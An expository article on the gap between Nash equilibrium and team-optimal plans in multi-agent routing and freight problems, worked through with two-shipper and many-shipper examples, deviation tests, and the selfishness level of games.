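# One Agent's Deviation and the Gap Between Nash Equilibrium and the Team Optimum

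## Team optimum, Nash equilibrium and what counts as a deviation

The gap between Nash equilibrium and the team optimum is the extra cost a group bears when its members each minimise their own cost instead of carrying out the joint plan that minimises the group's cost. Economists, traffic engineers and control theorists all study it because it arises in many systems where several decision-makers share a resource, such as a road network or radio channel. Each one's use changes the others' costs, and no one's own cost equals the cost to the group. Road traffic is the best-known case. In the Braess paradox, a new road can lengthen every driver's trip once they have all picked the route that is best for them.

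Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems*, consider independent shippers who belong to one carrier and send goods over a common network to one destination. The carrier wants to minimise the total cost. A selfish shipper may not follow the carrier's plan, because the plan with the lowest total cost often requires some shippers to take longer routes, much as a wireless device may have to use its own energy to relay other devices' data. A shipper with little computing power or a partial view of the network may also be unable to work out the plan, and may simply minimise the costs it can see.

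This matters more when the gap is larger. A carrier can let its shippers choose their own routes if it knows the total will barely rise, but if it knows the rise will be large, it has a reason to enforce the plan or change what shippers pay.

### Two shippers and their costs

A small version of the freight problem can illustrate every definition with numbers. Shipper 1 has 1 ton to move and shipper 2 has 2 tons. Each can use a shared road, use its own private road, or split its load between the two roads. On every road, the cost per ton equals the number of tons on that road.

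Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the tons that the two shippers send by the shared road, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. The shared road then carries $x_1 + x_2$ tons, and that is also its price per ton. Shipper 1 pays this price on its $x_1$ tons, and on its private road it pays $1 - x_1$ per ton for the remaining $1 - x_1$ tons. Shipper 2's bill has the same form:

$$C_1 = x_1(x_1+x_2) + (1-x_1)^2$$

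$$C_2 = x_2(x_1+x_2) + (2-x_2)^2$$

These are the individual costs. The team cost, which the carrier wants to minimise, is the load squared on each of the three roads, added up:

$$C = (x_1+x_2)^2 + (1-x_1)^2 + (2-x_2)^2$$

The team cost is $C = C_1 + C_2$. Suppose each shipper splits its load evenly, so that $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$. The shared road then carries 1.5 tons, shipper 1's cost is $C_1 = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1$, shipper 2's cost is $C_2 = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5$, and $C = 3.5$.

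### The team plan, best responses and equilibrium

In general there are $N$ agents. Agent $i$ makes a choice $u_i$ from the set of choices open to it. The joint choice $u$ lists every agent's choice, and $u_{-i}$ lists every choice except agent $i$'s. For the shippers, $u_i$ is $x_i$.

A *team optimum*, or team plan, is a joint choice $u^*$ that minimizes the team cost, so $C(u^*) \le C(u)$ for every joint choice $u$ that the agents could make. There can be more than one team optimum.

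An agent's *best response* is the choice that minimises its own cost, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint choice $u^\Diamond$ at which every agent is already playing a best response, so that for each agent $i$ and each alternative $u_i$,

$$C_i(u_i^\Diamond, u_{-i}^\Diamond) \le C_i(u_i, u_{-i}^\Diamond).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by deviating alone while the others stay fixed, but two agents may both be able to do better by deviating together. Nash deliberately considered only individual deviations. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's earlier theory of many-player games was about coalitions, while Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each participant acts independently.

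Suppose shipper 1 alone moves a tenth of a ton from the shared road to its private road, starting from the even split, so that $x_1 = 0.4$. Its own cost falls from 1 to 0.92, so the even split is not a Nash equilibrium. Shipper 2's cost also falls, from 2.5 to 2.4, because the cost of using the shared road has fallen. The team cost therefore falls by 0.18, from 3.5 to 3.32, so the even split is not a team optimum either. Shipper 1 considers only its own saving of 0.08 when it decides what to do, which is why the equilibrium differs from the team optimum.

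A *person-by-person optimum* is a joint choice at which no agent can lower the team cost by changing only its own choice. Every team optimum is a person-by-person optimum, but the converse can fail, as the two-agent part of an example in *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* (Bauso and Pesenti, 2012) shows. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team cost is $4x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 8x_1x_2 + 2x_2$. The cost is 0 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. When both choose 1, switching to 0 alone raises the cost to 6 for agent 1 and to 4 for agent 2. Although the agents share the same objective, they can lower the cost from there only by switching together.

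The trap arises because each agent must choose either 0 or 1. If the agents may choose any fraction in between, agent 2 can move from 1 to 0.75, which lowers the cost to 1.75. Agent 1 can then move to 0.75 as well, and the two can continue to zero in small steps, with one agent moving at a time and every step lowering the cost.

Team theorists often use "Nash equilibrium" to mean a person-by-person optimum, since a group whose members all minimise $C$ is a game in which everybody has the same cost. Xu and colleagues first define the term in that sense, then define it again a page later with individual costs. At a person-by-person optimum every agent is trying to minimise the group's cost, so the only possible problem is coordination, whereas at a Nash equilibrium in individual costs each agent is minimising its own. It is clearer to reserve "Nash equilibrium" for the second case.

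### Team theory and the static case

The economist Jacob Marschak introduced the team as a mathematical object. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), he proposed to begin the scientific study of organisations with "a particularly simple form of organization". The theory's basic results come from *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955), a discussion paper that became Roy Radner's 1962 journal article.

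Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, explains that members of an organisation usually differ in the actions they control, the information they have, and their goals. Marschak and Radner simplified this by giving everybody the same goal while keeping the differences in actions and information. In their full theory, a member's strategy is a rule that maps what the member observes to an action, and the team minimises expected cost.

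A team is *static* when each member's information depends only on outside events and not on what other members do (Yüksel and Saldi 2017, *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*). The two shippers form a static team if each knows the roads and the loads before either truck leaves. If shipper 2 could watch the shared road fill up before deciding, the team would be *dynamic*, because shipper 1's choice would affect what shipper 2 knows as well as the load on the road. Dynamic teams are much harder to analyse.

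Radner's main theorem, which Yüksel and Saldi later state in a more general form, concerns static teams whose cost is smooth and convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. Under mild technical conditions, such a team is at its optimum once no member can lower the cost by a small change of its own. The shippers' team cost $C$ is convex in this sense, so two shippers who both cared only about $C$ could take turns adjusting their own loads and would end up at the team plan. Any gap between equilibrium and plan in their case therefore comes entirely from the difference between $C$ and the individual costs.

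*When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025), the sequel to the freight paper, makes the opposite simplification to Marschak and Radner. It restores differing goals and removes information, so a "strategy" in its model is a decision, with no rule for responding to observations. It also leaves out randomness and keeps the static structure. This makes the effect of self-interest easy to isolate, but the results do not cover a team whose members disagree about the facts as well as the objective.

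### Team optimum and social optimum

A *social optimum* is a joint choice that minimises the sum of the individual costs. For very large populations of identical players, *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) uses the average cost instead. The two definitions are equivalent when the number of players is fixed.

People often use the two terms interchangeably, which is harmless for the two shippers because $C = C_1 + C_2$. In general, the two optima are guaranteed to coincide only when the team cost ranks joint choices in the same order as the sum of individual costs does. The definition of a team doesn't require this. For example, a carrier might care about delivery times while its shippers care about fees.

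In the freight model of Xu and colleagues, the shippers' bills need not add up to the team cost. The price per ton on road $l$ is $a_l + b_l z_l$, where $z_l$ is the load on the road, $a_l$ a fixed charge and $b_l$ a congestion rate, while the team cost for that road is proportional to $z_l^2$. The bills add up to the team cost if $a_l = 0$ and $b_l = 1$, as in their simulations, but not if some road has a fixed charge. If the shared road in the two-shipper example has a fixed charge of 1 per ton and the carrier's objective stays the same, the bills add up to $C + x_1 + x_2$. The joint choice that minimises this total sends less over the shared road than the team plan does.

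The sequel makes the mismatch explicit by giving each member a private version of the common parameters in the team cost. These parameters set the weights of each member's own load, of congestion and of any linear charge. The individual costs add up to the team cost when all the private versions match the common parameters.

If the sum condition holds and an agent saves itself an amount $g$ by leaving the team plan, the total cannot fall, so the other agents' combined cost must rise by at least $g$. This need not be true when the condition fails. In the example with the fixed charge, the two shippers could leave the team plan together and cut their combined bill, and only the carrier's objective would suffer. Results on the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, usually use the social optimum as the benchmark, so they apply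 to a team only when its cost agrees with the sum.

### Three events under one name

"Deviation from equilibrium" can describe quite different events, and published papers do not always make clear which one they mean. In the freight paper, Xu and colleagues write that some shippers may "deviate from the NE strategy, adopting the NE strategy", where NE stands for Nash equilibrium. The first "NE" is evidently a slip for "team-optimal", since their introduction describes the same move correctly. The slip recurs in their account of the experiment, which compares the total cost when all four shippers follow the team plan, when only shipper 2 switches to its equilibrium choice, and when all four switch. They describe the second case as shipper 2 deviating from the NE strategy, although shipper 2 is the only one playing it.

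It is safer to say where the agents start and who moves:

| Event | Starting point | Team cost | Own cost of an agent that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent leaves the team plan to serve itself | Team plan $u^*$ | Cannot fall | Can fall |
| All agents serve themselves | Team plan $u^*$, ending at equilibrium $u^\Diamond$ | Cannot fall | Can rise or fall |
| One agent leaves the equilibrium | Equilibrium $u^\Diamond$ | Can rise or fall | Cannot fall |

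The entries follow from the definitions. The plan minimizes the team cost $C$, so no deviation from it can lower $C$. An equilibrium need not minimize $C$, so an agent that deviates from it may lower the team cost. The agent cannot lower its own cost by doing so, because its equilibrium choice was already its best response.

Carmona and colleagues distinguish the first two events and also study the cases between them. Their "Price of Instability" is the most that a single player can reduce its cost by leaving the social optimum while everyone else stays. It measures the incentive to deviate but not the harm to others, because the population in their model is so large that one player has no effect on the rest. To study effects on others, they let a proportion $p$ of the population defect, and they show that the defectors have a lower cost than they would at the social optimum, which is the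 free-rider problem. In a small team, a single departure can change the total, as with the two shippers, where shipper 1 controls a third of the freight and shipper 2 controls the rest.

An agent that is the only one to leave the team plan, the *lone deviator*, has two natural choices. It can play its best response to the plan that the others are still following, or it can play its part in the equilibrium, as shipper 2 does in the experiment of Xu and colleagues. The equilibrium choice is a best response to the others' equilibrium behavior, not to the team plan, so it is generally not the most profitable deviation. The resulting rise in team cost can therefore differ from the rise that a fully self-interested shipper would cause.

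## Computing what one deviation costs

Anyone who knows all the cost functions can calculate exactly how much a deviation raises the team cost. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the team plan $u^*$ by minimising $C$.
2. Find the equilibrium $u^\Diamond$ by solving every agent's own minimisation problem at the same time.
3. Go back to the team plan and replace one agent's part of it, either with that agent's best response to the plan or with its equilibrium choice.
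4. Calculate the team cost of each joint choice and subtract the team cost of the plan.

The first step is an ordinary optimisation problem. The second is harder, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose, and usually no single function has its minimum at the equilibrium. A common method is to optimise the agents' choices in turn. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) does this for a road network shared by selfish human drivers and autonomous vehicles that try to minimise everybody's total travel time. Yi and Wei solve for one group's routes while holding the other's fixed, then swap, and repeat until the routes stop changing. They cannot guarantee that this always converges, but it did in all their experiments.

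There may also be more than one equilibrium. When a finite number of users route their own traffic over a network, an equilibrium exists under mild convexity assumptions, but uniqueness requires further conditions on the costs or the shape of the network (Shimkin, *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing*). Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, proved uniqueness for two points joined by several parallel links, and found that the same convexity conditions do not guarantee it on general networks. If there are several equilibria, the fourth step gives a different answer for each, so anyone giving a single figure for "the cost of self-interest" has to specify the equilibrium.

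### Solving the two-shipper example

The two shippers' costs are quadratic, so both solutions come from a pair of linear equations. Under the team plan, moving a little freight from a private road to the shared road must leave the team cost unchanged. For shipper 1 and shipper 2 respectively, this means

$$2(x_1+x_2) - 2(1-x_1) = 0, \qquad 2(x_1+x_2) - 2(2-x_2) = 0.$$

The solution is $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. Shipper 1 keeps its whole ton on its private road and shipper 2 splits its load evenly, so every road carries 1 ton and the total is 3.

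At the equilibrium, each shipper instead sets the derivative of its own bill to zero:

$$4x_1 + x_2 = 2, \qquad x_1 + 4x_2 = 4.$$

These equations have one solution, $x_1 = 4/15$ and $x_2 = 14/15$. The shared road now carries 1.2 tons and the total is 3.116. If the shippers start from the team plan and take turns adjusting, they approach this solution quickly. Shipper 1 moves to 0.25, shipper 2 responds with 0.9375, and shipper 1 then moves to 0.2656, about a thousandth of a ton from its equilibrium choice.

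The table also includes the joint choices in which only one shipper leaves the plan.

| Joint choice | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team plan | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 |
| Shipper 1 alone plays its best response | 1/4 | 1 | 0.875 | 2.250 | 3.125 |
| Shipper 1 alone plays its equilibrium choice | 4/15 | 1 | 0.876 | 2.267 | 3.142 |
| Shipper 2 alone plays its equilibrium choice | 0 | 14/15 | 1.000 | 2.009 | 3.009 |
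| Equilibrium | 4/15 | 14/15 | 0.858 | 2.258 | 3.116 |

The carrier's total rises more when shipper 1 alone leaves the plan than when both shippers pursue their own interest. It rises by 0.125 or 0.142 in the first case, depending on which choice shipper 1 makes, and by 0.116 in the second.

Only shipper 1 has a reason to leave the plan. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) splits the marginal cost of using a road into the delay a driver experiences and the delay the driver causes to others, and this split explains why the two shippers differ. Suppose shipper 1 moves a small amount to the shared road. It saves 2 per ton on its private road, because it avoids the price of 1 and lowers the price of everything it leaves there. On the shared road it pays only the price of 1, because the goods whose price it raises all belong to shipper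 2. So shipper 1 initially saves 1 for each ton it moves, and shipper 2 pays 1 more. Shipper 2 is alone on both of its roads under the plan, so it bears all the congestion it causes and the plan is already its best choice.

The third step assumes that one agent's choice never restricts what another can do. If the shared road could hold only 1 ton, shipper 2 would already fill it under the plan, and shipper 1 could not switch to it. Xu and colleagues exclude such joint limits in the sequel to the freight paper, so any agent's part of one joint choice can be combined with the other agents' parts of a different joint choice.

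### The deviator's gain and the harm to others

If the individual costs add up to the team cost, the rise in the total splits neatly into two parts. Write $u_i'$ for the choice agent $i$ makes when it leaves the plan, and $R_i$ for the rise in team cost that follows. Then

$$R_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} \left[ C_j(u_i', u_{-i}^*) - C_j(u^*) \right]}_{\text{harm to the others}} - \underbrace{\left[ C_i(u^*) - C_i(u_i', u_{-i}^*) \right]}_{\text{gain to the deviator}}.$$

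The cost of a deviation is the team cost after the move minus the team cost before it, with the deviator's own cost shown separately. When shipper 1 plays its best response, it gains 0.125 and shipper 2 loses 0.25, so the total rises by 0.125. When shipper 1 plays its equilibrium choice, it gains slightly less (0.124) and shipper 2 loses more (0.267), because shipper 1 moves a sixtieth of a ton more than in its best response.

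If shipper 2 keeps to the plan while shipper 1 moves $x_1$ tons, the harm to shipper 2 is $x_1$, shipper 1's gain is $x_1 - 2x_1^2$, and the total rises by the difference, $2x_1^2$. A small departure is therefore almost entirely a transfer from shipper 2 to shipper 1. For example, if shipper 1 moves 0.05 tons, it saves 0.045 and shipper 2 pays 0.05 more, but the carrier's total rises by only 0.005, which a carrier that watches only its total would hardly notice.

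A carrier can use the identity without knowing the cost functions, by comparing the total of the bills before and after a deviation. The identity fails when the bills don't add up to the team cost. In the earlier variant with a fixed charge on the shared road, if shipper 1 moved a quarter of a ton, the combined bills would rise by 0.375, but the team cost would still rise by only 0.125.

### When one deviator costs more than everyone

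The comparison between one selfish shipper and two depends on how their moves interact. Let $d_i = u_i^\Diamond - u_i^*$ be the change in agent $i$'s choice between the plan and the equilibrium, let $d_{-i}$ list the other agents' changes, and let $d$ list all of them. A quadratic cost equals its second-order expansion around the plan exactly:

$$C(u^* + d) = C(u^*) + G(u^*)^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d.$$

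Here $G$ stacks each agent's marginal team cost and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $C$. In the two-shipper example $G(u^*) = 0$, and the rise in team cost is

$$2d_1^2 + 2d_2^2 + 2d_1 d_2.$$

The first term is the rise if shipper 1 switches alone, and the second is the rise if shipper 2 does. The last term appears only when both switch. With $d_1 = 4/15$ and $d_2 = -1/15$, the three terms are $32/225$, $2/225$ and $-8/225$, which sum to $26/225$, or 0.116. Shipper 1 adds freight to the shared road, which makes the road more expensive, so shipper 2 takes some of its own freight off to save money. This also reduces the congestion shipper 1 caused.

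With any number of agents, the rise when everyone switches is

$$R_{\text{all}} = R_i + R_{-i} + d_i^\top H_{i,-i}\, d_{-i},$$

where $R_i$ is now the rise when agent $i$ alone adopts its equilibrium choice, $R_{-i}$ is the rise when everyone except agent $i$ does so, and $H_{i,-i}$ is the part of $H$ that links agent $i$'s choice to the others' choices. It follows that a lone switch by agent $i$ costs more than a switch by everyone exactly when

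$$d_i^\top H_{i,-i}\, d_{-i} < -R_{-i}.$$

$R_{-i}$ cannot be negative, because the plan has the lowest team cost. The interaction therefore has to be negative, and larger in size than the team cost that the other agents' moves would add by themselves. The condition also covers plans at the edge of what the agents can choose, where $G(u^*)$ may not be zero, because $R_i$ and $R_{-i}$ already include the first-order terms. If the cost is not quadratic, the condition is an approximation and is most accurate when the moves are small.

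In the freight model of Xu and colleagues, the interaction is the sum over all roads of $2\rho_l$ times the change in agent $i$'s load on road $l$ times the change in the other agents' total load there, where $\rho_l$ is the road's cost weight. It is negative when the others tend to withdraw from the roads that agent $i$ moves onto, with roads of larger $\rho_l$ counting for more.

Whether this happens depends on the shippers' loads, even with only two shippers. Suppose shipper 1 still has 1 ton but shipper 2 has $r$ tons, with $r$ between 1 and 2. Then $d_1 = (3r-2)/15$ and $d_2 = (3-2r)/15$, so shipper 2 withdraws from the shared road only if $r$ is greater than 1.5. If $r$ is less than 1.5, both shippers overuse the shared road, and universal self-interest costs more than a lone switch by shipper 1. The lone switch costs more when $r$ is greater than 1.5, as in the original example, where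 $r = 2$.

The cost of a best response to the plan has to be compared separately with $R_{\text{all}}$. The conclusion is the same in the example, because 0.125 is still more than 0.116.

A similar reversal can occur in traffic where each driver has a negligible effect on congestion. In Brown's model, some drivers minimise their own delay, and the rest also count the delay they cause to others. Brown considers networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. If delay on each road is a fixed time plus an amount proportional to traffic, and up to half of the drivers are selfish, total delay can be as much as $1 + r^s$ times its level under universal selfishness, where $r^s$ is the selfish share. Total delay can therefore be 10% higher than under universal selfishness when a tenth of drivers are selfish, and 50% higher when half are. Brown constructs networks that reach these worst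 cases.

The reversal can occur even when cooperators keep adjusting to what selfish agents do, as Brown's cooperative drivers do. It also occurs in the freight example. If shipper 2 kept adjusting to minimise the team cost after shipper 1 turned selfish, the two would settle at a total of 3.122, above the 3.116 they reach when both are selfish. Once one agent departs from the conditions for the optimum, the others may no longer lower the total by continuing to meet them.

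Unequal access to the roads matters here, because earlier work that Brown describes showed that cooperative drivers never raise the total on parallel roads if everyone can use every road. Brown's worst cases have three parallel roads, and the two kinds of driver can use different sets of them, much like the shippers with their private roads in the freight example. If both shippers could use all three roads, each would spread its load evenly over them, and the equilibrium total would be 3, the same as the plan's.

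*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) contains a result in the same direction for games in which each player picks a single resource whose delay rises linearly with use. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the players are completely altruistic and the rest completely selfish, the total delay at equilibrium is at most $(4-2\alpha)/(3-\alpha)$ times the optimum. This limit falls steadily from 4/3 to 1 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Because it is an upper limit for a whole class of games, it doesn't prove that every additional altruist lowers the total in every game.

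The total can also rise with more cooperation at the other end of the range, where almost everyone is selfish. On a six-road variant of the Braess network, Yi and Wei found that total travel time rose as the share of cooperative vehicles grew from zero to about 5%.

### Many identical shippers

If all the shippers are alike, their moves add to one another. Suppose $N$ shippers have 1 ton each, and each can use one common shared road and its own private road, with the same prices as before. The team plan puts $1/(N+1)$ of a ton from each shipper on the shared road, and the total is $N^2/(N+1)$. At equilibrium each shipper sends $2/(N+3)$, which is more than the plan allows whenever there are at least two shippers. Everybody errs in the same direction, so every interaction term is positive. The total rises by

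$$\frac{N(N-1)^2}{(N+1)(N+3)^2}.$$

A lone deviator that plays its best response to the plan sends $(N+3)/(4(N+1))$ of a ton over the shared road, and raises the total by

$$\frac{(N-1)^2}{8(N+1)^2}.$$

| $N$ | Total under the plan | Rise, one best response | Rise, one equilibrium choice | Rise, full equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.333 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 9.091 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.436 |
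| 100 | 99.010 | 0.120 | 0.0002 | 0.915 |

As $N$ grows, the rise from one best response approaches 1/8 and the rise at the full equilibrium approaches 1. With ten shippers, the rise at the full equilibrium is already about five times the rise from one best response.

Among identical shippers, a lone deviator does more damage with its best response than with its equilibrium choice, the reverse of the two-shipper example. The equilibrium choice is cautious because it is the best response when everyone else is also overusing the shared road. If the others keep to the plan, a shipper making that choice hardly uses the space they have left free. An analyst who tests a system by switching one agent to its equilibrium choice, as Xu and colleagues do, could therefore badly underestimate the damage a fully self-interested agent would do. With 100 shippers, the test would give a rise of 0.0002, while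 the best response would cause a rise of 0.12.

In this family of examples, when one shipper alone switches to its best response, the others together lose exactly twice what it gains, but they share that loss. With ten shippers, the deviator saves 0.084 and the nine others each lose less than 0.02.

With 100 shippers, the total cost at the full equilibrium is less than 1% higher than under the plan, but self-interest wipes out over 90% of the benefit of having the shared road. Without that road, every ton would travel by private road and the total cost would be 100. The plan uses the shared road to reduce this total by 0.99, while the equilibrium reduces it by only 0.075. In the limit of very many shippers, the benefit at equilibrium disappears.

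### Three joint choices in a four-agent network

Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on a larger freight network with four shippers and eleven edges (stretches of road). The first and third shippers can each choose among three paths to the destination, and the second and fourth between two. The edges have cost weights of 10, 8, 6, 7, 8, 10, 5, 8, 7, 6 and 10.

This network has many team optima. Any feasible joint choice is optimal if shipper 2's tons on its first path plus shipper 1's tons on its second and third paths add up to 11.7931. The team cost depends on how much each edge carries, not on whose goods they are, so two shippers can exchange places without changing it, though their individual costs can change.

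Shipper 2 has a lower individual cost at the equilibrium than under the team optimum, which Xu and colleagues take as its motive to deviate. They also report that its deviation contributes most to the difference between the set of team optima and the set of equilibria. Of the three joint choices they compare, the team plan has the lowest total cost, the full equilibrium has a higher one, and a deviation by shipper 2 alone has the highest. Their text gives only this order, so the size of the differences is unclear.

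The order is the same as in the two-shipper example, so by the condition derived above, the other three shippers' equilibrium moves must, on balance, take freight off the edges that shipper 2 moves onto, and this relief must exceed the cost their moves would cause by themselves. The fact that the joint choice "does not form an equilibrium", which is Xu and colleagues' explanation, can't be why the total rises, since the team plan is not an equilibrium either and has the lowest total of the three. With ten identical shippers, the joint choice with one deviator isn't an equilibrium, but it costs less than the equilibrium does.

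The middle case is also ambiguous because there are many team optima, and the cost of a lone switch depends on which one the others are following. For example, two shippers have 1 ton each and can use two public roads, A and B, both priced as before. Any joint choice that puts 1 ton on each road is optimal and costs 2. At the equilibrium, both shippers split their loads evenly between the roads. This is one of the optima, so the total cost does not rise when both act in their own interest. But if the carrier's plan is for shipper 1 to use only road A and shipper 2 only road B, and shipper 1 alone switches to its equilibrium choice, road A carries 0.5 tons, road B carries 1.5 tons, and the total rises to 2.5. If the plan had been the even split, the switch would have changed nothing. Xu and colleagues do not specify which team optimum the other three shippers follow in their experiment.

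The same problem affects their second version of the experiment, which changes the individual costs to make the game a *potential game*, meaning that any change by one agent alters its own cost and one common function, here the team cost, by the same amount. The equilibria are then exactly the team optima. They conclude that the total stays the same even if shipper 2 deviates. This is right if shipper 2's new choice and the others' choices belong to the same optimum. But if shipper 2 switches to its part of a different optimum, sending a different amount along its first path while shipper 1 changes nothing, the three quantities no longer add up to 11.7931 and the total rises.

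## Whether an agent gains by leaving the plan, and how the others can respond

A carrier that knows what a deviation would cost also needs to know which shippers have a reason to deviate. There are two ways to check this for an agent $i$. In the *deviation test*, the others keep to the plan, and agent $i$ has a reason to leave if its best response costs it less than its part of the plan:

$$\min_{u_i} C_i(u_i, u_{-i}^*) < C_i(u^*).$$

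In the *equilibrium test*, agent $i$ has a reason to leave if it pays less at the equilibrium than under the plan:

$$C_i(u^\Diamond) < C_i(u^*).$$

The deviation test isolates the effect of the agent's own move. The equilibrium test compares two joint choices that may differ in every agent's move, so its result also depends on how the other agents' moves affect agent $i$. Xu and colleagues used the equilibrium test to identify shipper 2 as the likely deviator in their four-shipper network.

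The two tests give the same result for each shipper. Shipper 1 pays 1 under the plan, 0.875 if only it leaves, and 0.858 at the equilibrium, so it has a reason to leave on either test. Shipper 2 pays 2 under the plan and 2.258 at the equilibrium, and it gains nothing if only it leaves, because its part of the plan is already its best response.

### When the two tests disagree

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each has a cost of 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector has a cost of 0 and the other agent has a cost of 3. The team plan is for both to cooperate. Under the deviation test, each agent has a reason to leave the plan, because defecting alone would cut its cost from 1 to 0. But both would then defect, and each would have a cost of 2. Under the equilibrium test, neither agent has a reason to leave, because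 2 is more than the plan's cost of 1, even though both would defect.

Shippers of equal size are in the same position. If both shippers have 1 ton, each pays 0.667 under the plan, 0.653 if it leaves alone and 0.68 at the equilibrium. In any group of identical shippers, each pays more at the equilibrium than under the plan if their bills add up to the team cost and they all act alike in each case, because they split a higher total evenly. The equilibrium test therefore never shows a motive to leave in such a group, however much a shipper would save by leaving first.

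The opposite error is also possible. Suppose agents A, B and C each have a cost of 2 under the plan, and only B has a choice to make. If B switches, the costs become 1, 1 and 5. B will switch, so these are the equilibrium costs, and A is better off than under the plan. The equilibrium test therefore counts A as a likely deviator, even though A has nothing to change and gains only because B switches.

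| Agent | Own cost under the plan | If it alone leaves | At equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipper 1 (1 ton, against 2 tons) | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.858 |
| Shipper 2 (2 tons, against 1 ton) | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.258 |
| Each of two equal shippers | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.680 |
| Each of ten equal shippers | 0.909 | 0.825 | 0.953 |
| Each agent in the prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent A | 2 | 2 | 1 |

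The second column of costs shows the best the agent can do by itself while the others keep to the plan.

*Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) describes a trip with two stages. In each stage, drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and a congestible road that takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of drivers on it. Total time is lowest when half the drivers use each road in each stage. A planner could send half the drivers along the congestible road twice, which takes them one hour, and the rest along the fixed road twice, which takes them two. At the equilibrium, everybody uses the congestible road twice and spends two hours. Nobody is better off at the equilibrium than under this plan, but any one driver in the slower half could save an hour by switching to the congestible road in both stages while the others followed the plan.

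The equilibrium test is at least sufficient in one important case. Su and colleagues consider traffic in which all drivers share one origin and one destination, and each is too small to affect congestion. One of their proofs implies that the fastest route used in the optimal plan takes no longer than the trip does at equilibrium. Any driver who would be faster at equilibrium can therefore save time by switching to that route while the others follow the plan.

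The deviation test is the right one for predicting who leaves first. The equilibrium test identifies the agents who would not mind if the whole plan collapsed, so threatening collapse cannot deter them.

### Measuring the temptation

The deviation test gives a yes or no answer. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much agents would have to care about the group to keep to the plan. They add $\alpha$ times the total payoff to each agent's own payoff. With costs instead of payoffs, agent $i$ minimises $C_i + \alpha C$, where $C$ is the sum of the individual costs. The *selfishness level* is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some social optimum is also a Nash equilibrium.

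Apt and Schäfer calculate the selfishness level from the *appeal factor* of each deviation from the optimum, which is the deviator's gain divided by the resulting loss to the group. The optimum withstands a deviation exactly when $\alpha$ is at least as large as the appeal factor. If there is a single optimum, the selfishness level is therefore the largest appeal factor of any profitable deviation, or the limit the factors approach if none is largest. If there are several optima, they take the lowest result among the "stable" ones, where no player would gain by moving alone to another optimum.

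When shipper 1 leaves the plan and moves $x$ tons to the shared road, it gains $x - 2x^2$ and the total rises by $2x^2$. The appeal factor is

$$\frac{x - 2x^2}{2x^2} = \frac{1}{2x} - 1.$$

This is 1 for shipper 1's best response of a quarter of a ton, 9 for a twentieth of a ton and 99 for a two-hundredth. It grows without limit as $x$ shrinks because the team cost is flat at its minimum, so a small move away barely affects the total but cuts shipper 1's own bill at a rate of 1 per ton. The selfishness level of the example is therefore infinite. Apt and Schäfer find infinite levels for the same reason in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much of the same product to make, and in a version of the tragedy of the commons.

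They take an infinite level to mean that giving players a share of the social welfare can't bring about cooperation. That is true if cooperation means reaching the optimum exactly, but a modest weight on the total can bring the shippers very close to it. If shipper 1 minimises $C_1 + \alpha C$ while shipper 2 keeps to the plan, shipper 1 moves $1/(4(1+\alpha))$ tons and the total rises by $1/(8(1+\alpha)^2)$. The increase is 0.125 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.031 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.00125 at $\alpha = 9$.

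The level also depends on details that hardly affect the shippers' situation. If freight travels only in quarter-ton pallets, shipper 1's smallest move has an appeal factor of 1, and the selfishness level is 1 instead of infinity. If shipper 2 has 3 tons instead of 2, the level is 1/2, however finely the shippers can divide their loads. The plan then puts 1.5 tons of shipper 2's freight on the shared road and none of shipper 1's. If shipper 1 moves a little freight there, the team cost rises by about 1 per ton while shipper 1 saves only 0.5 per ton. The team cost is no longer flat in the direction of shipper 1's move, because taking more of shipper 1's freight off the shared road would lower it further, but none is left there.

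A large selfishness level does not imply a large loss at the equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any positive selfishness level and any ratio above 1 of optimal welfare to welfare at the best equilibrium, some game has both. The two measures can also change differently with group size. In their public goods game, players keep their money or pay it into a pot, which the organiser multiplies by $c$ and shares out equally. The ratio is $c$ whenever there are more than $c$ players. The selfishness level, $(1 - c/n)/(c-1)$ for $n$ players, rises with $n$. When $c = 2$, it is 0 for two players, 0.5 for four and 0.98 for a hundred.

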